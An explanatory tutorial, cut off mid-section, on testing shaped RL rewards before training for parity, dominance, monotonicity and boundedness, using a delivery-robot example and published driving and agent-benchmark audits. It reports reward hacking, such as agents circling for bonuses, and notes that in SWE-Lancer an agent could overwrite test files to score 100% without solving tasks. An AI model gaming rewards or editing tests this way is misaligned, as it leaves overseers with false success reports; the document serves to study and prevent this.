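# Checking a shaped reward before training: parity, dominance, monotonicity and boundedness

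## Shaped rewards and what can be checked before training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. The reward often arrives too rarely to learn from, as when a robot earns a point only at the end of a long errand. Designers therefore add smaller rewards and penalties along the way, which is called reward shaping. These additions change what the program learns to do, sometimes for the worse, and a full training run is a slow and expensive way to find that out. Designers can catch some of these faults before training by testing the reward's code and numbers. Four properties can be tested this way: parity with a baseline, dominance of success over side rewards, monotonicity and boundedness.

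### The basic vocabulary

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes the standard model, in which at each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, moves to a next state and receives a reward. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state. A person can write a policy by hand, but training usually produces it. A policy may choose among several actions with fixed probabilities instead of always taking the same one.

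A complete run from start to end is an episode, and its record, with the states, actions and rewards in order, is a trajectory. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its return, G. Many designers count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives on the 101st step adds only about 0.37 to the return. With γ = 1 there is no discount and every reward counts in full, so anyone checking a reward has to know which γ applies. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, computed returns without a discount, which they describe as the generally accepted choice for episodic tasks. But nearly all the papers they examined used a discount to help the learning algorithm.

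The reward itself has two parts. The task reward, R, measures the outcome that the designer wants. A shaping term is any reward or cost that the designer adds to guide learning instead of measuring that outcome, and F stands for all the shaping terms together. The shaped reward is their sum, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) writes in the usual notation as

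$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s')$$

where s is the state before the step, a the action and s′ the state after it. The agent trains on R + F, while people go on judging it by R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out. Most of the trouble with shaping comes from that split.

Designers often don't say which part of a reward is the task and which part is guidance. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and were confident that 13 of them used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. They studied eight of those 13 in detail and found this information in none of them.

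### Why designers shape, and what can go wrong

Early in training, a policy acts more or less at random. If random behaviour never reaches the goal, the agent receives no reward and has nothing to learn from, so it keeps acting at random. Devidze adds that when the agent does succeed after a long sequence of actions, it has little information about which of them led to the success.

Shaping can greatly improve an agent's success rate, but it can also lower it. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Over ten training runs of 3,000 episodes each, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 2.3% of their last hundred episodes, while agents with hand-written and tuned bonuses succeeded in all of them. In another of their grid worlds, with four connected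 rooms, the unshaped agents reached 27.2% and the agents with hand-written bonuses only 17.7%.

In the best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the mistake with a simple example. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move in the right direction earns an extra 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back again nets 1. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than it would from any trip to the goal.

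The same fault occurs in rewards that language models write. One generated reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave +0.02 for every forward step, and Wang and colleagues report that the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. Giving each bonus only once stops that kind of accumulation, but they note that a one-time bonus can still change which of two trajectories has the higher return.

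Circling is easy to see. Knox and colleagues think a less visible failure may be worse, in which shaping speeds up learning and pleases the designer, but nobody notices that the new reward has lowered the best performance the agent can reach. Both failures are usually called reward hacking. *Reward Function Design*, an online essay, applies the term to any reward function that rewards behaviour contrary to what the programmer intended. Knox and colleagues object that the term implies that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

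### Two senses of "invariant"

Programmers use the word "invariant" for a condition that must hold whatever input a program receives. A reward can also have invariants, such as that no single reward ever exceeds 1, or that a crash never receives a higher reward than no crash. Parity, dominance, monotonicity and boundedness are all invariants of this kind, called design invariants.

Policy invariance is a separate property, which shaping has when adding the shaping terms leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher average return. The term goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), which examined what changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. (Klassen's slides present this paper under the same title.) Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for the discounted change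 in a number assigned to each state, is guaranteed to be policy-invariant under stated conditions.

Writers on reward design often shorten the term to "invariance". Devidze lists invariance, interpretability and informativeness as three desirable properties of a reward, and observes that hand-written rewards for subgoals often lack invariance. Devidze also works with a weaker version, in which every optimal policy under the new reward is optimal under the old one, but some of the old optimal policies may no longer be optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats invariance more broadly, cataloguing what stays the same in many objects computed from a reward when the reward is transformed.

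A reward can satisfy either of the two senses without satisfying the other. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the optimal policies unchanged but breaks a rule that no single reward may exceed 1. The +0.02 reward for a forward step is well under any such limit, yet it produced an agent that walked in circles.

### The four properties

No single published source appears to define these four properties as a set, so what follows are working definitions.

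- Parity: shaping adds nothing to the return of a chosen baseline policy, such as doing nothing or the controller now in use, and no policy gains on that baseline through shaping alone.
- Dominance: every trajectory in a better outcome class has a higher return than every trajectory in a worse one.
- Monotonicity: with all else fixed, more of a good outcome never lowers the reward and more of a bad outcome never raises it.
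- Boundedness: each single reward, and separately the whole return, stays between stated limits.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward function. The one exception it names is a manual list of eight sanity checks by Knox and colleagues. The checks cover, among other things, whether the reward matches human consensus about which of two trajectories is better, whether it implies a higher risk tolerance than people have, whether it omits something that matters, and whether learned policies show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages.

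Several of those questions need human judgement, and the last needs a trained policy. The 2024 review also raises the practical problem that, in a domain as complex as driving, nobody can verify by hand that a reward encourages no unwanted behaviour. Parity, dominance, monotonicity and boundedness are much less demanding, and they are precise enough for a designer to test by arithmetic or with a short program.

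### Single rewards, trajectories and policies

A configuration-level check tests a shaped reward before training, using only the reward's code, weights and caps, the step limit, the discount and the rules that end an episode. How much it can establish depends on what the claim is about.

Some claims are about single rewards, such as "no step ever gives a reward above 1" or "a harder collision never gets a higher reward than a softer one". The designer can check these using only the settings and the range of inputs the reward code may receive, by evaluating the code over that range. Monotonicity is a claim of this kind, as is the part of boundedness that concerns individual rewards.

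Dominance and limits on the return are claims about whole trajectories, and the designer can use the settings to calculate a worst case for them. For example, if no step's reward exceeds 0.2 and no episode runs past 100 steps, no undiscounted return exceeds 20. If the property holds in the worst case, it holds for every trajectory. If it fails in the worst case, the reward may be at fault, or the calculation may have included trajectories that cannot happen, such as one that collects a bonus at every step when the environment allows it only at every tenth. To tell which, the designer needs a fact about the environment that the reward code does not contain.

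The remaining claims concern policies. A policy rarely produces the same trajectory twice, so its score is an average over the trajectories it might produce:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)]$$

Here π is the policy, τ is a trajectory and 𝔼 is the average over trajectories, weighted by their probability. This average depends on how often the policy crashes, gets stuck or succeeds, which usually can't be determined from the settings alone. Some conclusions don't require those frequencies, however. A bound that holds for every trajectory also holds for any average of them. If a baseline can produce only one trajectory, such as a machine that never moves, its score is that trajectory's return. And if no possible trajectory gains on such a baseline through shaping, no policy can either, so a parity check can reach a conclusion about policies without training one.

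Dominance ranks every successful trajectory above every failed one, but it does not guarantee that policies with higher success rates have higher average returns. Suppose that every success returns between 1 and 2 and every failure between 0 and 0.9. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time, with returns of 1 for successes and 0 for failures, averages 0.6. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time, with returns of 2 for successes and 0.9 for failures, averages 1.45, so training on this reward favours it even though it succeeds less often.

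Published rewards show the same gap. Knox and colleagues used nine rewards for self-driving cars to compare two imagined trajectories, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The other two ranked the trajectories correctly but failed a test of policies, which measured how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed at 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate of the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

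None of this required training an agent, but it did require the full settings. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one had thoroughly described its reward, discount, rules for ending an episode and step length. For the other nine, they had to write to the papers' authors for the missing details.

Even a correct claim about returns is little help in predicting what a learning algorithm will do with them. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward for language models that gives small weights to format checks and the largest weight to a correct final answer. The paper states an ordering of total rewards that comes close to dominance, but notes that the ordering guarantees nothing about the learning signal once training has normalised (rescaled) the scores.

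### A delivery robot

We can test the four properties on a small invented example. A robot has to carry a parcel through a building with four checkpoints. The original reward gives it points every time it enters a checkpoint. A repaired version gives points for each checkpoint only once per episode and increases the penalty for crashing.

| Setting | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +1 | +1 |
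| Entering a checkpoint | +0.1 at every entry | +0.1 at the first entry only |
| Each step | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Crash | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| What ends an episode | delivery, crash or 50 steps | delivery, crash or 50 steps |
| Discount | none (γ = 1) | none (γ = 1) |

The task reward, R, is the +1 for a delivery. The checkpoint bonus, the step penalty and the crash penalty make up F. Counting the crash penalty in F means that R depends only on whether the parcel arrived, although a crash is arguably an outcome in its own right, which would put its penalty in R.

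The reward code does not contain three further facts about the building and the robot: every delivery passes all four checkpoints, the fastest delivery takes 10 steps, and the robot can re-enter a checkpoint every second step by moving out and back in. The baseline policy is to stay parked, and steps pass for a parked robot just as they do for a moving one.

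## Parity: comparing the reward with a baseline policy

A parity check against a baseline policy, such as the parked delivery robot, has two parts: neutrality and no false gain.

Shaping is neutral if it adds nothing to the baseline's average return. Write J_R(π) for the average return that a policy π earns from the task reward alone, J_F(π) for what it earns from the shaping terms, and J(π) for the sum of the two. Neutrality for a baseline π₀ then means

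$$J_F(\pi_0) = 0$$

No false gain means that a policy no better than the baseline at the task does not score above it on the shaped reward:

$$J_R(\pi) \le J_R(\pi_0) \quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\pi) \le J(\pi_0)$$

When a policy breaks this rule, the size of its false gain is J(π) − J(π₀).

### Parking, crashing and touring the checkpoints

A parked robot delivers nothing and receives the 0.01 step penalty 50 times, so its return is −0.50. That return comes entirely from shaping, so neither version of the robot's reward is neutral.

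Under the original reward, a robot that crashes on its first step receives one step penalty and the 0.3 crash penalty, for a return of −0.31. Like the parked robot, it delivers nothing, but it scores 0.19 more because the crash ends the episode. The crash penalty subtracts 0.30, but the robot avoids 49 step penalties, which add up to 0.49. Even without checkpoint bonuses, crashing before step 20 scores higher than parking, and crashing at step 20 scores the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) warns of similar faults in agents that learn to find dangerous situations for a mobile robot. Such an agent may collect intermediate rewards repeatedly or force a final reward too early.

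The repaired reward raises the crash penalty to 1.0, so an immediate crash now returns −1.01. A robot might collect checkpoint bonuses before it crashes, but these add up to at most 0.4. A crash can therefore return at most 0.4 − 1.0 − 0.01 = −0.61, which is below the return for parking.

However, the repair leaves another false gain. A robot that visits each checkpoint once and then waits until the time limit gets a return of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10, which is 0.40 more than the parked robot gets, without delivering anything.

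| Trajectory | Task reward | Original return | Repaired return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked for 50 steps | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Crash on the first step | 0 | −0.31 | −1.01 |
| Four checkpoints, no delivery | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fastest delivery | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The fastest delivery still returns far more than the tour. But a robot that has not yet learned to deliver can raise its score by touring the checkpoints, and may stop improving there. Some gain for partial progress is intentional, because the designer added the bonuses to get the robot to leave its parking space. Potential-based shaping avoids this conflict by rewarding progress along the way and subtracting the 0.40 by the end of the episode. With ordinary bonuses, the designer has to decide how large a false gain to accept.

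These results depend on the step limit and the discount as well as on the penalties. With any limit above 101 steps, crashing at once would again be better than parking, even with the repaired penalty. At 200 steps, for example, a parked robot would get a return of −2.00. A discount has the opposite effect because it shrinks the later step penalties. With γ = 0.95, parking returns about −0.18, which is better than an immediate crash even under the original reward. A designer who changes either setting should therefore repeat the check.

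### Computing neutrality and sampling for false gains

Neutrality is a claim about a single known policy. If the baseline is a parked robot, the designer only has to add up the shaping terms along its one possible trajectory. If the baseline's behaviour varies from run to run, the designer has to average that sum over many runs of the same policy.

The no-false-gain condition covers every possible policy, and nobody can list them all. The designer instead writes down reference trajectories that fail at the task in different ways, such as crashing at once, driving back and forth, or getting stuck after three checkpoints. The return of each can be calculated with simple arithmetic. If one of them beats the baseline, and a policy can reliably produce it, the reward has a false gain. If none does, the reward may still have a false gain from a trajectory that isn't on the list. For example, a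 designer who had compared only parking and crashing would have approved the repaired reward without noticing the robot that tours the checkpoints.

The robot's task is simple enough to put a limit on the return of every failed run. Every run that ends without a delivery or a crash lasts 50 steps and collects at most 0.4 in bonuses, so no failed run can return more than −0.10, and the largest possible false gain over parking is 0.40. Driving in traffic has no such simple limit. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that methods for automatically generating critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automatic validation. Such methods might supply reference trajectories that a designer would not think of.

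### Adding a constant to the reward

A designer could make the repaired reward neutral by giving the robot a reward of 0.50 at the start of every episode. The return would then be 0 for a parked robot, −0.51 for an immediate crash, 0.40 for the checkpoint tour and 1.80 for the fastest delivery. This raises every return by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change, and the checkpoint tour still has a false gain of 0.40 over parking.

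Neutrality is therefore useful mainly for reading scores, since a positive return then means "better than the baseline". It has little effect on what the robot learns, and some training methods remove such a constant anyway by subtracting the average score of a group of attempts. If the reward is discounted, the constant has to be added at the same step in every episode, because adding it at the end would shrink it more in a long episode than in a short one.

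A constant added at every step is different. It adds more to long episodes than to short ones, so it can change which trajectory scores higher. If an amount c is added at each step, and two trajectories last T₁ and T₂ steps, the undiscounted difference between their returns becomes

$$G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2) + c\,(T_1 - T_2)$$

Suppose the designer adds 0.01 per step to the original reward, which cancels the step penalty. Parking now returns 0 and an immediate crash returns −0.30, so the reward is neutral and crashing immediately no longer beats parking. A crash after four checkpoints still beats parking, since it returns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10. The reward also no longer favors faster deliveries, since a delivery on step 50 now scores as much as one on step 10.

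If the designer instead adds 0.05 per step to the repaired reward, a parked robot collects a net 0.04 at each of 50 steps, for a return of 2.00. The fastest delivery ends the episode after 10 steps and returns 1.80. The robot therefore earns more by staying parked than by delivering promptly, and it earns the most by holding the parcel and delivering it at the last moment.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies compare when all episodes have the same length or never end. One of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined gives 1 at every step, in a task with no time limit and no rule for ending an episode, so every policy receives the same amount. Another subtracts 0.01 at every step in a task that ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. This penalty is smaller when the episode ends sooner, whether the car arrives or crashes.

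### The driving review

Knox and colleagues' review of driving rewards, first circulated in 2021 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, is an early application of this kind of comparison to published work. Besides the four sanity checks mentioned earlier, they check for shaping that isn't guaranteed to be safe, attributes that measure the same outcome twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. In the published version, they treat a failure of any of the last three checks as a warning and a failure of any of the other five as a fault in the reward. The eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had all used trial and error, adjusting the weights or terms until the trained car behaved well enough.

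The comparison between a parked car and one that crashes halfway belongs to the second check. It is close to a parity check with inaction as the baseline, although the papers did not separate the task reward from the shaping, so Knox and colleagues could compare only total returns. They estimated these from each paper's settings, filling gaps with assumptions such as a route of 1 km. Here are one of the two rewards that ranked the crash below parking and three of the seven that did not:

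| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town, paid by the metre | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, with a target speed | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |

The intersection reward ranks the three correctly. It is similar to the robot's reward and gives +1 for arriving, −0.01 per step and −10 for a collision. Parking for the full 20 seconds gives a total of −1, a much smaller penalty than a collision.

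In the roundabout task, the car earns points for speed ten times a second. It gains 625 points over half the route and loses 10 for the collision. The per-metre reward is similar, since the car earns 500 points over 500 metres, while a total collision subtracts only 0.00002 for damage and 2 for leaving the lane. The last reward in the table has the same fault as the original robot's reward. It penalises the car each second for missing its target speed, so a parked car loses about 6,000 points before the time limit. Running out of time subtracts 50 points, the same as a collision.

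The seven rewards that favoured the crash all came from papers in which Knox and colleagues confidently identified shaping, and the two that ranked the crash below parking came from papers that they confidently judged to have none. The review does not point out this split. Nine rewards are too few to show that shaping caused the difference, and one of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world safety standards. But shaping could explain the split, because points for speed or distance accumulate along the whole route, while a crash deducts points only once.

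### Indifference points

Ranking a crash below parking is a low bar. It does not settle how many successful trips should make up for one crash, which Knox and colleagues test with an indifference point. This is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

$$G(\tau_{idle}) = p\,G(\tau_{succ}) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_{crash})$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G(\tau_{idle}) - G(\tau_{crash})}{G(\tau_{succ}) - G(\tau_{crash})}$$

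For the intersection reward, p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. A car that gets across on more than 83.5% of its attempts, and crashes on the rest, scores higher than one that never sets off. To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length}$$

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. For an intersection about 20 metres across, this gives one collision every 0.11 km.

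The other reward that ranked the crash below parking was for driving through crowds. It gives p = 0.9617, or one collision every 1.02 km, and is the strictest of the nine. (This p uses a crash return of about −2,342, calculated from the reward function as the paper defines it. The appendix prints −515.71.) Even this collision rate is far higher than that of the drunk teenage drivers mentioned earlier, which Knox and colleagues estimated by multiplying the rate for US drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37.

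The repaired robot reward also does badly on this test. A robot that crashes halfway through the fastest delivery, after two checkpoints, returns 0.2 − 0.05 − 1.0 = −0.85, so p = 0.35 / 2.15, or about 0.16. A robot that crashes on five of every six runs and delivers on the other still scores slightly higher on average than a parked one.

By the definition above, this is not a false gain, because the task reward counts only deliveries, and a robot that delivers once in six runs scores higher than one that never delivers. If that seems wrong, the crash penalty belongs in the task reward, and its size should reflect how many deliveries would make up for one crash. A parity check cannot determine that size, because it takes the task reward as given.

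*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends this kind of comparison with a metric that checks a person's preferences between distributions of trajectories against those a reward implies. A distribution describes a policy better than a single trajectory does because it includes how often each outcome occurs. According to the paper, the metric may mislead designers if the stated preferences do not match what the person really believes.

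### Whether heavy penalties teach the agent not to move

Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to demanding much larger crash penalties. An untrained car crashes often, so if the penalty is large enough, the learning algorithm may correctly estimate that driving with its current policy scores worse than staying still. The car then stops moving, gathers no more driving experience, and never improves. The repaired robot reward can produce the same result. A robot early in training that delivers on one run in ten and crashes halfway on the rest averages about −0.64, so it could raise its score by staying parked.

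They reply that a lenient reward is the wrong fix. Whether a given penalty discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car drives, so the penalty would have to grow as the car improved. But the true reward describes the task and should not change with the driver's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating leniency as temporary shaping, in which the collision penalty starts small and rises to its true value by the end of training, so that the final reward has the right tolerance for risk.

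This is a plausible plan, but the review did not test it, and the authors list such a demonstration as future work. Some evidence that penalties need not cause passivity comes from *RLVP* (2026), which trained agents that issue commands and penalised them for destructive actions. Compared with training on outcomes alone, the penalty cut destructive actions to a sixth, and the agents issued more productive commands than before. The paper sets four conditions for such a penalty:

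- It applies to a concrete action that a program can verify, and never to a mere lack of progress.
- The reward for the outcome remains the main reason to complete the task.
- The agent receives a credit for the compliant action.
- The agent can reach the compliant action early in training and cannot easily game it.

The robot's step penalty breaks the first condition, because a parked robot still incurs it. The third condition needs a parity check, because a credit for compliance is itself a shaping bonus, and an agent that collected it without doing the task would have a false gain.

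### Choosing the baseline

Inaction is the easiest baseline to check because it usually produces a single trajectory, but it is not always possible or safe. In one highway driving task, cars could not go slower than 40 km/h and stopping would have been dangerous, so Knox and colleagues used a car that never entered the road as the baseline and gave it a return of 0. Inaction can also earn reward by accident. Another driving reward compared the car's speed with a target and gave partial credit when the speed was off, so a car that stood still for ten seconds received 25 points.

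For a language-model agent, inaction means returning an empty answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten widely used benchmarks for such agents. One of them, τ-bench, includes airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. It counts a refusal as correct if the booking database stays unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. A designer who used these test scores as training rewards would reward the agent for doing nothing.

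An inaction baseline can also miss serious faults. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any task. An agent that did nothing would leave those files alone, so the baseline would not reveal this fault. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or could not pass even with it.

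The current controller is a more demanding baseline, because its runs include the kinds of failure that training will start from. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to test reward models that score video of a robot at work. In one task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but in some failed runs it opens the upper drawer instead. The researchers ran the initial policy, labelled each run, and scored all the runs with the reward model Robometer. Runs that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, against 0.32 for all runs. The initial policy succeeded 17% of the time, so a policy that always opened the wrong drawer would be worse at the task. If its runs also averaged 0.61, its reward would still be nearly twice that of the current controller, which is a false gain.

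Their reason for using the overall average comes from a standard model of gentle training, in which a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. In that model, an outcome c becomes more common at a rate that depends only on how its reward compares with the average:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Here p(c) is the frequency of the outcome, r is the reward for a run, and 1/β, which starts from zero, measures how strongly training optimizes the reward. The averages are over the initial policy's runs. Adding the same constant to every run's reward has no effect because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

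Training confirmed this. After training on Robometer, the robot opened the wrong drawer on 25% of runs, up from 14%. Success also rose, so anyone tracking only the success rate would have missed the problem. When Luo and colleagues trained the same policy on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete, success rose and wrong-drawer runs barely changed. Their check predicted the result correctly in all nine of their studies, seven of them before training. The check took between 120 and 512 runs, while training a policy once took 5,040.

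Besides the settings, the check needs an existing policy and a person or simulator to label that policy's failures. It cannot detect a failure that the policy never produces. Luo and colleagues note that full training creates new behaviour, so their formula is a first approximation. Their nine studies cover only two simulated tasks.

A reference answer, which is a solution that the designer believes is correct, provides a baseline at the other end of the scale. (Some rewards subtract the reference answer's score, so that matching it earns zero.) Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, used both a reference answer and inaction as baselines on a set of industrial data-analysis tasks. They checked that every reference solution scores 1.000 and that an agent that does nothing scores 0.000. The score for inaction matters because the right decision in 31 of the 97 tasks is to stop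 early. Unlike τ-bench, DMAIC-Bench gives credit for stopping only if the agent also provides the analyses that justify it, so an agent cannot earn that credit by doing nothing.

If the same person makes the same error in the reference answer and the scoring program, testing one against the other may not reveal it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their two scores cannot rule out the possibility that a rule was misapplied in both places, and they asked human experts to confirm the labels separately. The two scores also don't test any score between 0 and 1, so they can miss partial answers that earn too much.

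*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts other benchmark audits by what they examine. Some examine the instructions, reference solutions and grading scripts, some check whether the grader's verdict matches what happened, and some compare an agent's report of its work with the record. The paper adds that every score also depends on the tools the agent acts through. A do-nothing run may never call a tool that misreports the agent's actions, in which case the baseline's score will look correct despite the fault.

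## Dominance: making success outrank every sum of side rewards

A parity check compares policies with one chosen baseline. Dominance is a broader comparison, between every successful trajectory and every failed one. A reward has this property if the lowest return of any success is higher than the highest return of any failure:

$$\min_{\tau \,\in\, \text{success}} G(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \,\in\, \text{failure}} G(\tau)$$

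The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the margin. If a task has more than two outcome classes, such as a delivery, a harmless failure and a crash, the designer ranks them from best to worst, and the inequality must hold between each class and the one below it.

### Calculating both sides

Nobody can list every trajectory, but the inequality needs only the two extremes. Let W be the task reward for a success, and let a failure earn no task reward. If the shaping terms add up to at least F_low on any successful run and at most F_high on any failed one, dominance holds whenever

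$$W + F_{\text{low}} > F_{\text{high}}$$

The designer can work out both limits from the weights, the caps on how often a bonus pays, and the step limit.

The delivery robot's original reward fails this test. If the robot starts close enough to a checkpoint, it can move in and out and enter it 25 times in 50 steps. It collects 2.5 in bonuses and loses 0.5 in step penalties, for a return of 2.0 without delivering anything. The fastest delivery has a return of 1.3, and a delivery that enters each checkpoint once and finishes on the last step has a return of only 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9.

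Under this reward, a robot gets more by circling for 40 steps and then taking the fastest route (1 + 2.4 − 0.5 = 2.9) than by only circling. The highest-scoring policy therefore still delivers the parcel, though at the last moment. But a robot that learns to circle before it learns to deliver may keep circling, because switching to prompt delivery would lower its return by 0.7.

Under the repaired reward, circling earns nothing extra, so the highest-scoring failure is the checkpoint tour, which returns −0.1. The slowest delivery returns 0.9, which leaves a margin of 1.0.

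The figure of 0.9 depends on every delivery passing all four checkpoints, which is a fact about the building. A designer who didn't know this could assume that the slowest delivery collects no bonuses. That delivery would then return 0.5, which is still above −0.1, so the repaired reward passes the dominance check on its settings alone. It makes sense to try this cautious calculation first and look for facts about the environment only if it fails.

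The step limit matters here as it did for parity. With a limit of 300 steps, a delivery on the last step would return 1.4 − 3.0 = −1.6, which is less than the −1.01 for crashing on the first step. The slowest delivery would still return more than every run that times out, since both would incur the same step penalties.

### Checking with the wrong discount

All of these sums use γ = 1. A reward that passes the dominance check without a discount may fail it with the discount used in training.

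With γ = 0.95, a reward on step 50 shrinks to 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8% of its face value. The +1 for a delivery on the last step is then worth 0.081, while a checkpoint bonus on step 2 is worth 0.095. Suppose that the fastest route passes the checkpoints on steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, and compare two robots under the repaired reward:

- One robot collects all four bonuses at once and then waits until the time limit. It returns 0.328 − 0.185 = 0.143.
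- The other waits for 40 steps, takes the fastest route and delivers on step 50. It returns 0.042 + 0.081 − 0.185, or about −0.06.

The failure outranks the success, and it also outranks any delivery by a robot that waits 23 steps or more before setting off. Prompt delivery is still the best policy, because a robot that sets off at once returns about 0.88, but training could lead a robot that has so far learned only to deliver late to stop delivering.

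The simplest repair is to increase the final reward. A delivery reward of 5 would be worth 0.405 on the last step, more than four checkpoint bonuses can ever be worth. A discount closer to 1 also works. With γ = 0.99 and the original +1, the slowest delivery earns about 0.48 more than the best failure.

### From trajectories to policies

Even when a reward has dominance, the policy that succeeds more often may score lower. For example, take two policies under the repaired reward, again without a discount. Policy A delivers in 10 steps on 60% of its runs, and on the rest it visits every checkpoint and runs out of time. Policy B delivers on 70% of its runs but takes all 50 steps to do so, and it stays parked on the rest.

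$$J(A) = 0.6 \times 1.3 + 0.4 \times (-0.1) = 0.74$$

$$J(B) = 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = 0.48$$

Training would favour A, which delivers less often. A gains from being fast when it succeeds and from collecting bonuses when it fails.

A weaker guarantee does survive. Suppose that returns within each class vary by at most e, and that the lowest success exceeds the lowest failure by D. Call the lowest failure L. A policy that succeeds with probability q scores at least L + qD, which is its score if every run is the worst of its class. A policy that succeeds with probability p scores at most L + pD + e, since no run can be more than e above the worst of its class. The policy with success rate q therefore wins whenever

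$$q - p > \frac{e}{D}$$

Without crashes, the robot's successful episodes return between 0.9 and 1.3 and its failed ones between −0.5 and −0.1, so e = 0.4 and D = 1.4. A policy is sure to score higher only if its success rate is about 29 percentage points higher, and B leads A by only 10. A robot that crashes on step 50 without reaching a checkpoint gets a return of −1.5, which raises e to 1.4, D to 2.4 and the required lead to 58 points.

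Raising the delivery reward narrows the gap. At +10, again without crashes, D is 10.4 and the required lead falls below 4 points. B then beats A by 6.78 to 6.14. But B takes five times as long to deliver, so a designer might still prefer A. In that case, the task reward should account for speed but doesn't.

### Caps and gates

The repaired robot reward achieves dominance through a cap, since each checkpoint is rewarded only once. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) uses a cap in language-model training. It samples several answers to a problem, rewards those that agree with the most common one, and then adjusts the reward by at most 0.05 for the quality of the reasoning. An answer that starts at 1 can't fall below 0.95, and one that starts at 0 can't rise above 0.05, so successful answers always rank higher. But success here means agreeing with the most common answer, which the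 paper acknowledges may be wrong. When it is wrong, the cap still keeps it ranked above any correct answer.

A gate is stricter than a cap, because it pays side rewards only after a success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the general form:

$$R = R_{\text{goal}} + g(R_{\text{goal}}) \cdot (R_{\text{aux1}} + R_{\text{aux2}} + \dots)$$

The gate g is near zero for a wrong answer and larger for a right one. For an agent that answers questions by searching, the guide uses F1 · sigmoid(F1) as the gate, where F1 measures an answer's overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with an F1 of 0 receives nothing from the side terms, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 receives 31% of them, and an answer with an F1 of 1 receives 73%.

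This gate keeps a wholly wrong answer at 0 but sets no minimum score for right answers. One of the side terms is a penalty on actions, and if the side terms add up to less than about −1.37, a fully right answer scores below 0, and so below a wholly wrong one. A gate of this kind therefore still needs a cap on the penalties.

*StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images as well as text, uses a gate with fixed weights:

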